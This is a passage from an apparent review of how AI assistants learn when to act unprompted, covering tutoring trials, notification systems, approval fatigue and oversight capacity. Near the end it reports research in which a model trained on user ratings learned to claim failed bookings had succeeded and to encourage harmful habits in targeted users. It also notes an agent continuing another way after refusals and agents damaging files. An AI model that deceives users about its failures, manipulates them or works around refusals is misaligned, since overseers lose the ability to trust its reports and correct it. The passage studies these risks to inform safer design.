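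An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines why GPT Base lowered exam scores. Its users' most common message was "What is the answer?", and GPT Base answered that message correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it. But wrong answers don't seem to explain the lower scores, because its logical errors on a practice problem had no significant extra effect on the matching exam problem. The researchers concluded that students had used it as a crutch. GPT Tutor withheld answers but also had the correct solutions, so the researchers can't say how much of its advantage came from withholding answers.

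The students misjudged how much they had learned. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had done worse on the exam, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better. A system trained on their approval, as code editors are trained on acceptances, would not have learned to stop giving them answers.

Later studies suggest that how students use a tutor matters more than whether they have one. In an undergraduate statistics course, *Beyond Access* (2026) compared students who used a language model with guidance, without restrictions or not at all. The groups didn't differ significantly in assisted practice, but on a quiz without help the guided users scored 16 points above the unrestricted ones, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 33. Students were grouped by what they actually did, so the more diligent ones may have chosen the guided approach. *Do LLM Tutors Actually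 Teach?* (2026), a review of such studies, notes that long-term access to Khanmigo, the tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy, didn't automatically lead to substantial tutoring. It found much less evidence about lasting learning than about performance on the task at hand.

### A language-model tutor that speaks first

GPT Base and GPT Tutor both responded only when students wrote to them. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a tutor can start the conversation. They asked 117 adults to solve calculus problems on paper, with a phone camera above the page and GPT-5.6 Sol as the tutor. One group's tutor saw only typed messages. Another group's tutor could also see the page when the learner sent a message. The last group's tutor also checked the page at regular intervals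 and could speak unprompted.

At each check, this proactive tutor could wait, point out a serious error, or help a learner who had been stuck at the same step for some time. Waiting was the default, and a pause alone didn't count as being stuck. When it pointed out an error, it gave one hint and left the correction to the learner. It waited after 96% of its 5,047 checks. It sent 167 messages to 32 of the 40 people in its group, and 157 of the messages concerned errors.

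Everyone took a nine-question test before and after a 35-minute session. The average score rose from 3.3 to 4.6, with no detectable difference between the groups. After adjustment for first-test scores, the averages were 4.9 for the proactive group, 4.7 for the group with typed messages alone, and 4.2 for the group whose tutor saw the page only on request. The study was too small to rule out a difference, since it had an 80% chance of detecting one only if it was about 1.3 points, as large as the average gain. Learners who started with low scores may have gained more from the proactive tutor, but the researchers looked for this only after seeing the data and treat it as a hypothesis.

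Learners liked the unprompted messages. On a seven-point scale, those who received them gave an average rating of 5.5 to the statement that the messages supported progress and 2.5 to the statement that the messages interrupted. Twelve people in the group wanted more initiative, including 11 who had already received some. But learners disagreed about what the tutor should volunteer. One wanted it to "only point out mistakes unprompted" and not volunteer the next step. Kotalwar and colleagues conclude that a single setting for "more or less proactive" is too coarse, because it combines when the tutor helps, what it helps with and how much of the work it does.

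Kotalwar and colleagues cite an earlier study of video lessons, by Otmani and colleagues, in which a mentor that spoke first led to more interaction, while learners felt more in control with one that waited. Learning didn't differ significantly in that study either. Controlled trials of proactive language-model tutors have therefore shown that people can enjoy them, but not yet that people learn more from them.

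### What a work assistant can borrow

Kotalwar and colleagues suggest that people may have welcomed their tutor's messages because the tutor reacted to errors rather than pauses, though the reason may also be that it sent few messages. An assistant could follow the same rule, since a wrong date in Ruth's draft is a better reason to message her than a minute without typing.

An assistant should also account for the effect of its own help when judging whether a user still needs it, as the revised HelpNeed predictor does. If the assistant has corrected the dates in Ruth's emails for a month, those correct dates don't show that she would get them right without help.

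Sometimes an assistant can check whether it was right to stay silent, as Deep Thought does. If it says nothing about a clash and Ruth misses the dentist, it can learn from the missed appointment without any feedback from her. Most office work can't be checked this way. Nobody grades whether a meeting would have gone better on Friday, and too few people face the same decision for the assistant to learn the best answer from them. Tutoring systems, by contrast, use questions that have known answers and that thousands of students work on.

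The finding that one good policy suits nearly all students probably doesn't transfer to AI assistants. The CK-12 students all needed to answer the same questions correctly, so an aid that worked for one usually worked for others. Users of an assistant want different things, as the surveys of developers showed.

Withholding help is justified only if the user wants to learn. During the day, Tom may need the median of a list of expenses and have no interest in how to find it, so a hint would rightly irritate him. In the evening, the same question may come from his coursework, and an immediate answer would undermine the learning he is paying for. The assistant can't use his past acceptances to tell these situations apart, because he may gladly accept the answer in both. It should let him say which subjects he wants to learn, and use a higher threshold for giving help with those.

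Some people need to keep a skill even if they don't want to practise it. Bastani and colleagues point to pilots, whom the US Federal Aviation Administration advised to use autopilot less so that they could still fly when it failed. They argue that workers who never learn a task may also be unable to check an AI system's work on it. An employee who needs to keep a skill could agree to do an occasional task without help, to test whether they still have it. Their satisfaction with the assistant would not show this.

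## Notification systems that learn what to send and when

Tutoring researchers judge help by a later test, because students may welcome help that teaches them nothing. Companies that send phone notifications also look beyond the user's immediate reaction, but most look at whether the person returns to the app. Their systems decide every day whether to contact hundreds of millions of people unprompted, and the companies have published many of the results. A notification corresponds to the *suggest* level of initiative, so these systems learn whether and when to send a suggestion, but not which level of initiative to take.

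### How a message reaches the phone

Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, describe how LinkedIn chooses which notifications to send. Activity on the site produces hundreds of candidate messages for each member. At regular intervals, one model scores the waiting candidates, partly by how likely the member is to click, and the best one goes to a second model. That model chooses whether to send it as a push notification, show it as a number on the app's icon, or do nothing. The second model's inputs include what the member has received in recent hours and how long ago they last visited.

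Companies use a person's past reactions to predict which notifications they will click. Facebook's system, for example, uses the share of notifications about a given friend or group that the user has clicked, according to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*. Systems can decide timing separately. Meta's *Instagram Notifications AI system* explains that Instagram sends most notifications immediately but holds less urgent ones until the user seems likely to respond. Many companies also limit how many messages a person can receive in a day or week. Under a weekly limit, a dull message on Monday can keep a useful one from being sent on Thursday.

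### How counting clicks leads to muted apps

Suppose a photo-sharing app has five messages it could send Tom each day, and the chances that he clicks them are 20%, 10%, 6%, 4% and 2%. Each message also carries a 0.1% chance that he turns the app's notifications off for good. The app sends the most promising messages first.

| Messages a day | Expected clicks in two weeks | Expected clicks in a year | Chance he has muted the app within a year |
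|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 61 | 31% |
| 3 | 4.9 | 80 | 67% |
| 5 | 5.7 | 71 | 84% |

A system that earns a point for each click and loses nothing for an ignored message will send all five messages, because even the weakest adds 0.02 clicks. Over a year, three messages a day do better than five, and over three years one or two do best. A two-week test would seem to favor five, since they bring in 15% more clicks than three. Muting the app also hurts Tom, because it silences the messages he wanted.

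Ranking notifications by clicks can also favor people who would have seen the content anyway. Suppose Ruth opens an app every evening. When it notifies her about a friend's photo, she clicks 50% of the time, but she would have seen the photo 48% of the time without the notification. Tom seldom opens the app. He clicks 10% of the time and would otherwise have seen the photo 1% of the time. A system that ranks by clicks notifies Ruth, even though the notification raises her chance of seeing the photo by only 2 percentage points and would raise Tom's by 9. Ranking by this increase would select Tom instead. Meta (2022) describes Instagram's switch to this second method, which sent substantially fewer notifications than its click model without reducing use of the app.

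### Pinterest's weekly limits

Pinterest, where people collect images, set a separate weekly notification limit for each person. Eugene Yan (not the Yan who tested permission rules) explains the method in his review *Push Notifications*, and Zhao and colleagues published it in 2018. The method depends on estimating how the number of notifications affects the chance that someone unsubscribes, but ordinary logs are misleading. Someone who unsubscribes after one message has received only one, so low volumes appear to cause unsubscribing. Pinterest therefore gave each user a random weekly maximum and trained its model on that maximum, whether or not the user stayed long enough to reach it.

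Another model predicted how active people would be in the fifth week after unsubscribing. The value of a given volume is then

(chance of unsubscribing) × (active days if they unsubscribe) + (chance of staying) × (active days if they stay).

Suppose three messages a week give Ruth a 1% chance of unsubscribing and 3 active days a week if she stays, while seven give her an 8% chance and 3.1 active days. If she unsubscribes, she will visit only one day a week. Her expected number of active days is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 2.98 with three messages and 2.93 with seven, so she should get three. Tom has the same chances of unsubscribing and the same active days if he stays, but he would still visit 2.9 days a week if he unsubscribed. His expected number is 3.00 with three messages and 3.08 with seven, so he gets seven. The formula counts his annoyance only to the extent that it reduces his visits,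 which it barely does.

Pinterest raised each person's message limit until another message would add too little. It sent 6% to 24% fewer messages, people clicked 11% to 31% more of them, and engagement with the site rose by 1% to 3%. The system sent fewer emails to the most active users, who visited about as often without them, and more to people who had been active on only one to three days in the past four weeks. Those people then visited more, but this doesn't show whether the extra messages were good for them, which depends on why they had been staying away.

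Twitter set its daily notification limits to increase both logins and the number of people who kept notifications on, and it waited two months before recording the outcomes it trained on. Personal limits worked better for active users, while limits for groups of similar users worked better for less active ones. As with the walking app, people who seldom react provide too little data for a model of their own.

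### Duolingo's rotating reminders

The language-learning app Duolingo sends people a daily reminder to practise and learns which reminder to send. Its system, which Yancey and Settles described in a 2020 paper, is a bandit like the one that chose aids for CK-12's science students. According to Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo*, the reward is a completed lesson, and the engineers began by analysing about 200 million reminders.

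Duolingo compares each practice reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner, because some reminders go only to people who were likely to practise anyway. Suppose 60% of learners with a long streak do a lesson after a reminder about the streak, but 58% do one after any other reminder. Suppose also that 20% of learners do a lesson after a general reminder, and 15% of the same types of learner do one after a different reminder. The streak reminder has three times the success rate of the general one, but it raises the rate by only 2 points, while the general one raises it by 5.

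An ordinary bandit would settle on the best reminder and repeat it until people stopped noticing it. Duolingo reduces the score of any reminder the learner has seen recently:

score today = usual score − penalty × 0.5^(days since last seen / half-life).

Suppose one reminder usually scores 0.05 and another 0.04, and that seeing a reminder lowers its score by 0.03, a penalty that halves every ten days. The day after Ruth sees the first reminder, its score is 0.05 − 0.028, or 0.022, so the second goes out instead. If she hadn't seen the second recently, the first would take 16 days to overtake it again. Duolingo based this decay on the forgetting curve it uses to schedule vocabulary.

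Instagram later had the same problem. Its models tended to favour friends and types of post that people had clicked before, and Meta warns in *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) that such repetition can lead people to turn notifications off. Instagram now multiplies a candidate's score by a factor below 1 for each way it resembles a recent notification. If a notification about a close friend's story scores 0.30, and the factors are 0.6 for repeating the friend and 0.8 for repeating the type of post, its score falls to 0.144, and a notification about someone else's post that scores 0.20 is sent instead. Meta reports significantly fewer notifications and a higher click rate, but gives no figures.

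### Learning from whole sequences

A notification at noon affects how welcome the next one will be in the evening, so LinkedIn began to train its system on sequences of decisions. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that learns from logs of past decisions, without experimenting on members during training. The system may overestimate the value of choices that rarely appear in the logs. In a live test, a standard algorithm sent 7.7% more notifications, but visits didn't rise enough to justify the increase. LinkedIn then added a term that lowers the estimated value of choices that are rare in the logs. With this term, volume fell by 1.7% and visits rose slightly.

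LinkedIn has since replaced that method, which was hard to work with because several training runs on the same data could produce systems that behaved very differently. Ocejo and colleagues describe the replacement, a decision transformer, which uses the kind of network behind language models. The network takes in a member's recent history, with each decision labelled by the rewards that followed it, and learns which decisions tended to precede which results. Engineers then specify a good result, and the network produces the decision that usually came before one. They set the target at about the 70th percentile of what is likely for that member at that moment, because a target far outside the usual range causes erratic behaviour. The rewards cover predicted clicks, actual visits and a penalty for volume, and the engineers can adjust the target for each separately.

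Douyin, ByteDance's video app in China, has over a billion users and cannot evaluate each of them every few minutes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, describe a system that ends each decision by choosing when to make the next one, from minutes to a day later. It replaced one that planned each person's notifications the day before. Its reward is

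(the user becomes active) − λ × (the user revokes permission to send notifications),

and the engineers can change λ, the weight on losing permission, without retraining. In training λ varies between 0 and 1, so a lost permission apparently never counts for more than one visit, although it ends every later chance to notify that person. The new planning still cut notifications that arrive within 20 minutes of the last one by 36%. Another part of the system cut the share of people who get more than 30 a day by 9%. Zhang and colleagues class anything from one to 20 a day as moderate.

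Other recent systems use generative models to choose or write the message. *PushGen* (2025) describes a video app whose language model writes notifications in set styles, such as suspenseful, emotional or practical. People clicked 14% more often, but the number of daily users rose by only 0.067%. At Kuaishou, another Chinese video app, *HGenPush* (2026) reports a 1% higher click rate from the first version of a generative recommender and 0.13% more daily users. Better wording evidently increases clicks much more than it increases the number of people who use an app.

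The table shows what each of the main systems rewarded and what happened when the company tried it on live users.

| System | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, 2018 | Active days, allowing for people who unsubscribe | 6–24% fewer messages, engagement up 1–3% |
| Duolingo, 2020 | A completed lesson | Daily users up 0.5%, lessons up 0.4%, retention of new users up 2% |
| Twitter, 2022 | Logins and people still reachable | Daily users up 0.62% on iPhones and 0.39% on Android |
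| LinkedIn, 2022 | Predicted clicks and visits | Visits up 0.24%, 1.7% fewer messages |
| LinkedIn, 2025 | Predicted clicks and visits, with a penalty for volume | Visits up 0.72% over the earlier method, 1.7% fewer messages |
| Douyin, 2026 | Becoming active, less revoked permissions | Active days up 0.28%, 1.9% fewer revoked permissions |

Each company compared its new system with its own previous one, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. The direction of the results is fairly consistent, though. Several systems sent fewer notifications and still got more visits, which means their predecessors had been sending some that didn't help the company either.

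### When sending less pays off later

LinkedIn's 2025 test lasted a week and Douyin's lasted two. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less, while the companies care about results over a quarter or a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of 26 experts from online platforms and universities at a workshop.

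Facebook ran a much longer test, in which some users got only the notifications most relevant to them. Their time on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than that of people who had received notifications as usual. Other changes that put quality first have followed a similar course. When YouTube ranked sensational videos lower, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. When Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group, those people saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active after two years. Effects can also shrink, as they did at Pinterest, where showing a number on the app's icon raised daily users by 7% soon after launch but by only 2.5% in the long run.

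Short tests miss such effects because people click right away but get annoyed slowly. In Tom's example, 7% of people who get five messages a day have muted the app after two weeks, compared with 84% after a year. The workshop's participants estimated that changes to social media ranking take about a month to reach half their eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%. Short tests also leave out people who don't open the app during the test, and these may include people who are already tired of it.

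Complete reversals seem to be rare. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Microsoft found no test in which a clear result in one direction later became a clear result in the other. But companies usually stop tests that start badly, so they seldom learn whether an early loss would have turned into a gain. Two months may also be too short, since Facebook reported its gain after a year. Sigerson and colleagues list changes to quality and relevance among the few kinds whose results reverse more often, and cutting weak notifications is such a change.

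Even a better early measure can stop predicting long-term use once a company trains on it. One participant at the workshop imagined a platform that finds that people active after seven days are usually active after 60, and so starts sending a notification every seven days. Activity at seven days would rise, but activity at 60 days might not. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026), a review, recommends tracking retention for 30 days and treating opt-outs and mutes as limits that no gain in clicks can offset. Douyin's λ instead lets enough visits outweigh a lost permission.

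### Reminders to take a walk

All these systems, even Duolingo's, reward some use of the app. HeartSteps, which researchers have developed over a decade, instead aims to get sedentary adults moving. According to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, the first version of HeartSteps combined a wrist-worn activity tracker with an app that suggested short walks and breaks from sitting, and prompted people to plan the next day's exercise.

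The trial of that version ran for 42 days with 37 adults, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*. Up to five times a day, at times participants had chosen, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion. It sent nothing if the tracker showed the person was already walking. Researchers call this a micro-randomised trial because the app randomises each decision to send a message, not just which group a person joins.

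The design mostly avoids the problem of one-sided feedback because the tracker counts steps whether or not the app has sent a suggestion. The researchers can therefore compare what people do after a suggestion with what the same people do when the app sends nothing. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* reports that the later *HeartSteps II* trial lasted a year, long enough to see people tire of suggestions.

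The DIAMANTE trial used the same kind of measure to test a learning system. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* describes how people with diabetes and symptoms of depression received a daily message chosen by the system, a daily message chosen at random, or only a weekly question about their mood. The main outcome was the change in their daily steps over 24 weeks. The random group lets researchers separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of getting any message.

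Even a well-intentioned app may lack such an objective. JOOL Health, a wellbeing app in Yan's review, compared its messages by how often they led people to open the app and record how they were. A step count is also an incomplete measure, since a suggestion that gets Ruth to walk may still have spoiled her dinner. But the people in these trials had signed up for a programme to make them more active, so they shared the system's goal.

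### What an assistant's maker has to choose

HeartSteps and Pinterest both randomise messages and estimate their effects, and an assistant could use the same method to learn when Ruth wants to hear about a clash in her calendar. What it learns will depend on what its maker rewards. "Your dentist's appointment overlaps the project meeting, and everyone is free on Friday at ten" gives her all the information she needs, while "There's a problem with your Thursday" makes her open the app to find out more. A system rewarded for clicks or visits will learn to send the second message, and PushGen's suspenseful style suggests that it would learn this quickly. A system rewarded for help she accepts would do better. One rewarded for clashes she resolves in time would do better still, and it could also learn from the times it sent no message.

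The period over which the maker counts rewards matters as much. Retraining every few hours, as Cursor does, can correct a bad suggestion but can't show which users will be tired of suggestions months later. A maker could keep a small random group of users at a lower level of initiative for a year and compare them with other users. This would delay some useful help for that group, but no faster test would show the long-term effect.

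Whether people's annoyance shows up in the data depends on how easily they can leave. Pinterest and Douyin could learn from muting because it takes only a few taps. An assistant that holds a person's mail, rules and months of learned preferences is much harder to give up. Its user is like Tom in the Pinterest example, who kept visiting after he unsubscribed and so received more messages. In Johari and Schmit's model, too, the platform is careful with its users only because they might leave. The maker of an assistant can restore that incentive by letting Ruth turn off one kind of help without losing the rest, and by counting each time she does so as a failure even if she keeps using the assistant.

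## Rubber-stamping and drift toward more initiative

Ruth can turn off only the help she notices, and busy people stop noticing. Suppose her assistant asks before it does anything, and she approves every request without reading it so that she can get back to work. This is called rubber-stamping. The assistant's log records these approvals the same way it records the ones she has thought about.

Say the assistant sends 100 requests a month and Ruth doesn't want 10 of them. If she reads every request, she refuses those 10, and her approval rate is 90%. If she reads only a fifth, picked by chance, and approves the rest unread, she catches 2 of the 10, and her approval rate is 98%. In general,

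approval rate = 1 − a × u,

where a is the share of requests she reads and u is the share she doesn't want.

Suppose the system raises the initiative level once the approval rate reaches 95%. With u at 10%, that happens when Ruth reads half of the requests or fewer. The assistant would then start acting without asking if she was distracted but stay at *ask first* if she was careful, even though its judgement and her wishes are the same in both cases.

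An approval rate can also rise because the assistant has improved, or because Ruth now wants things she used to refuse. Both lower u and are good reasons for more initiative, but you can't tell them from a fall in a by the rate alone. A 98% approval rate could equally come from an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time and a user who reads everything, or from one that is wrong 20% of the time and a user who reads a tenth.

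### Why the level seldom comes down

Once the assistant acts without asking first, Ruth can object only by undoing what it did. Suppose 10 in every 100 of its actions are unwanted, whether or not it reports them. When it reports, she reads a fifth of the reports and undoes half of the unwanted actions she finds, because the others aren't worth the trouble. If it stops reporting, she comes across one in 20 of the unwanted actions and again undoes half.

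| Level | Objections per 100 actions | Apparent approval |
|---|---|---|
| *Ask first*, Ruth reads everything | 10 | 90% |
| *Ask first*, Ruth reads a fifth | 2 | 98% |
| *Act and report* | 1 | 99% |
| *Act without reporting* | 0.25 | 99.75% |

Each rise in initiative makes the evidence for the next one look stronger. A rule that lowers the level when approval drops below 90% wouldn't stop this. At *act and report*, Ruth undoes only a tenth of the unwanted actions, so an assistant that got everything wrong would still have 90% approval and wouldn't trigger the rule. In practice, Ruth would start looking more closely long before the assistant got that bad, but a moderate decline could go on for months.

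This is an autonomy ratchet, in which initiative rises easily and seldom falls. It is the reverse of the trap that one-sided feedback creates for a cautious assistant. An assistant that acts too often collects fewer refusals than one that suggests too often, because an ignored action still takes effect and an ignored suggestion does not.

Raising the system's level of initiative can be defended because questions don't protect Ruth if she isn't reading them. With the values used earlier for her, and if she wants 90% of the actions, acting is worth 0.60 on average and a question she reads is worth 0.67. Suppose an unread question lets the action through after a wasted click, which reduces the value by 0.05 to 0.55. If she reads a fifth of the questions, asking is worth about 0.57 on average, slightly less than acting.

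So the rise in initiative does Ruth no immediate harm, but the estimate behind it could harm her later. The assistant now puts the chance that she wants an action at 0.98 when it is 0.90, and it may apply that figure to cancelling client meetings, where a mistake would lose her 20. The best response to her inattention is to ask her fewer questions and choose the ones most likely to get a "no".

### What happens in a coding agent

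Figures have been published for Claude Code, but no comparable ones for office assistants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which removes permission prompts, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) In its account of auto mode, Anthropic says users accept 93% of permission prompts.

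These users raised the level themselves, so the figures measure drift in people, not in a system that learns from them. The figures also predate the release of auto mode.

The 93% approval rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how many prompts people read as well as how many actions they don't want. Assuming people refuse only what they don't want, a 7% refusal rate means that 7% of the actions were unwanted if they read every prompt, 14% if they read half and 35% if they read a fifth.

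**Earned trust.** Auto-approval rises gradually, as one would expect if people slowly came to rely on the agent. Users also had reason to rely on it. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have wanted auto-approval from the start and taken a while to find the setting.

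Anthropic suggests that experienced users monitor the agent better, letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interruptions partly support this. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input.

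Interruptions partly replace refusals. If each turn brings three permission prompts and a user refuses 7% of prompts, that user objects at least once in about 20% of turns. If the user then switches to auto-approval and interrupts 9% of turns, they are objecting less often than before, even though their interruption rate has gone up. Only a combined count of refusals and interruptions would show whether oversight had increased.

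Anthropic says that constant prompts lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has also named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Usage figures can't measure approval fatigue well, because people who are tired of prompts and people who trust the agent turn on the same setting.

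The share of users who auto-approve could rise with experience because of who keeps using the tool. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day, so the experienced group is made up of very heavy users. Suppose 20 of 100 new users auto-approve, and 50 of the other 80 give up on the tool. Then 20 of the remaining 50 auto-approve, and the share has risen from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

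There is some evidence for selection of this kind. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people who appeared to be novices at the task abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The analysis doesn't track whether people leave the product. Experts also got about 12 actions from each prompt, compared with five for novices, and the difference remained after controlling for the kind of work and the value of the task. Some people therefore delegate more because they know how to direct the agent.

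Fatigue alone is an unlikely explanation, since people who had stopped watching wouldn't interrupt more often. All four explanations probably contribute. But an assistant can't work out from an average which of them apply to Ruth. If half of the experienced users interrupted 16% of turns and the other half 2%, the average would still be 9%.

### What people say about their own approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were much alike.

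These are self-reports, so participants probably overstated how careful they were. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, many more than said they read the requests carefully. Participants also volunteered, so people with strong views on permissions may have been more likely to take part.

Reading less can be sensible. Some interviewees relaxed because the agent worked in a sandbox, where it could do little damage, and 31.8% of those surveyed watched less closely once an agent had proved reliable. Others had deadlines, including one who described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of the code. An assistant can learn little from sandbox approvals about what the same person would allow elsewhere, and it may learn nothing from approvals given under a deadline.

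Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" shouldn't count, by themselves, as evidence that a person wants the system to make the same decision in future. Their conclusion applies to any method that learns from past decisions, including the permission predictor that Wu, Yang and colleagues built. The participants in the predictor study had no work waiting, though, so their answers were probably deliberate.

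A record of refusals can also mislead. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. His approval rate would have improved from then on, because Codex was no longer making requests for him to refuse.

The prompts themselves cause some of the fatigue. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done. The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports counted under both. A prompt usually shows a command, such as one that runs a setup script, but not what the command will do to the user's files. Someone who can't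 judge a request by reading it has little reason to read the next one. People rarely post about uneventful days, so these proportions don't show how often either problem occurs.

### A reviewer who gets tired

Sending a person more requests can make the system less safe if their attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with a guard program that decides which of a coding agent's actions need a human decision. The test set has 125 actions, 83 of which should not have run without approval. The simulated reviewer catches every bad action up to a fixed number of reviews, called its capacity. Each review past that lowers the chance of catching a bad action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches that minimum by the 65th review.

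| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Bad actions missed at that share | Bad actions missed if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest policy sends the reviewer about two thirds of the actions. Sending fewer lets more of the guard's mistakes through, and sending more tires the reviewer. As Turan says, this result comes from a model, and the pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The miss rates are high because the actions were chosen to be difficult. The model also overestimates reviewers, because it assumes they start out perfect, whereas participants in Yan's experiment approved 40% of the overstepping actions put to them in a day of only 18 prompts.

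When an assistant learns from approvals, each approval is weaker evidence of what the user wants if the user has less capacity to review the request. Ruth's "yes" to the third request of the morning is better evidence of her preferences than her "yes" to the fortieth.

### When the user's wishes change

So far, Ruth's wishes have stayed the same while the assistant's estimate of them drifted. But wishes do change, and an assistant that refused to adapt would be no better. Suppose she wanted to approve every reply in January and says in June that she no longer wants to see routine ones. If the assistant has handled those well and she knows its record, it should do as she says.

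Her June wish is less trustworthy if the assistant helped produce it. Perhaps its weekly summary listed the replies that went well and left out the two that confused a client. Perhaps she has lost track of which clients expect what, so handing everything over is now easier.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, defines an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in keeping with their values. Deferring to a machine or losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars hasn't been disempowered in this sense. By that standard, Ruth may delegate as much as she likes, provided she isn't mistaken about what the assistant does on her behalf.

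The assistant's designer still has to choose whether to judge the assistant by what Ruth wanted in January or by what she wants in June. Using her January wishes would never let her change her mind, but using her June wishes would score an assistant that wore down her objections as highly as one that earned her trust. There is no settled answer, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues, whose experiments come next, cite a 2024 paper by Carroll and others for the view that the proposed solutions may all depend on unrealistic assumptions.

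### Training a model on approval

A system can end up influencing people without planning to if training rewards approval and some ways of getting approval are bad for the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, over several rounds of conversation, rating and training.

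One of their settings resembles *act and report*. The user asks the assistant to book something for a trip, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure. Users rated the assistant badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. An office assistant that writes its own reports could also hide its failures.

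In another setting, users described a harmful habit, and some of them gave a thumbs-up to any answer that encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage the habit, while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the change.

The researchers' remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead.

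The users were simulated and the models are old and small, though the effect also appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters. The targeting is the most important result for learning initiative. Personalisation means treating people differently according to how they react, so a system that learns who wants more initiative can also learn who doesn't check its work. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when each user has their own model.

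Sharma and colleagues looked for similar effects in real conversations, using a model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 without reading any themselves. Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, about one conversation in 6,000 had severe potential for the kind closest to initiative, in which the user hands over an action that ought to express their own values. In a typical case, the assistant wrote a message to the user's partner or relative and the user sent it unchanged.

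The researchers then compared ratings in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval was below average where the text showed that the user had acted on the assistant's words or judgements, and many of these users expressed regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs kept rating the conversations highly, presumably because they hadn't found out that the beliefs were false.

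These comparisons show a correlation but don't establish its cause, because people choose which conversations to rate and each rating covers a whole conversation. They suggest that approval at the time and approval afterwards can move in opposite directions, as tutoring researchers found when students liked help that taught them nothing.

Companies usually train with a preference model, which scores answers by how well people are likely to judge them, rather than on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each. This didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. The result is less worrying than the thumbs data suggested, but it means that ordinary training wouldn't remove the problem either.

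### Remedies

No one seems to have published a test of a remedy for drift in an assistant that learns its initiative level. Researchers have tried some remedies in related systems and have only proposed others.

**Fewer and fuller reviews.** This approach has been tested most directly. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and undo it. The user is prompted only about sensitive files and reviews the changes once at the end. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time, as often as usual, with fewer prompts.

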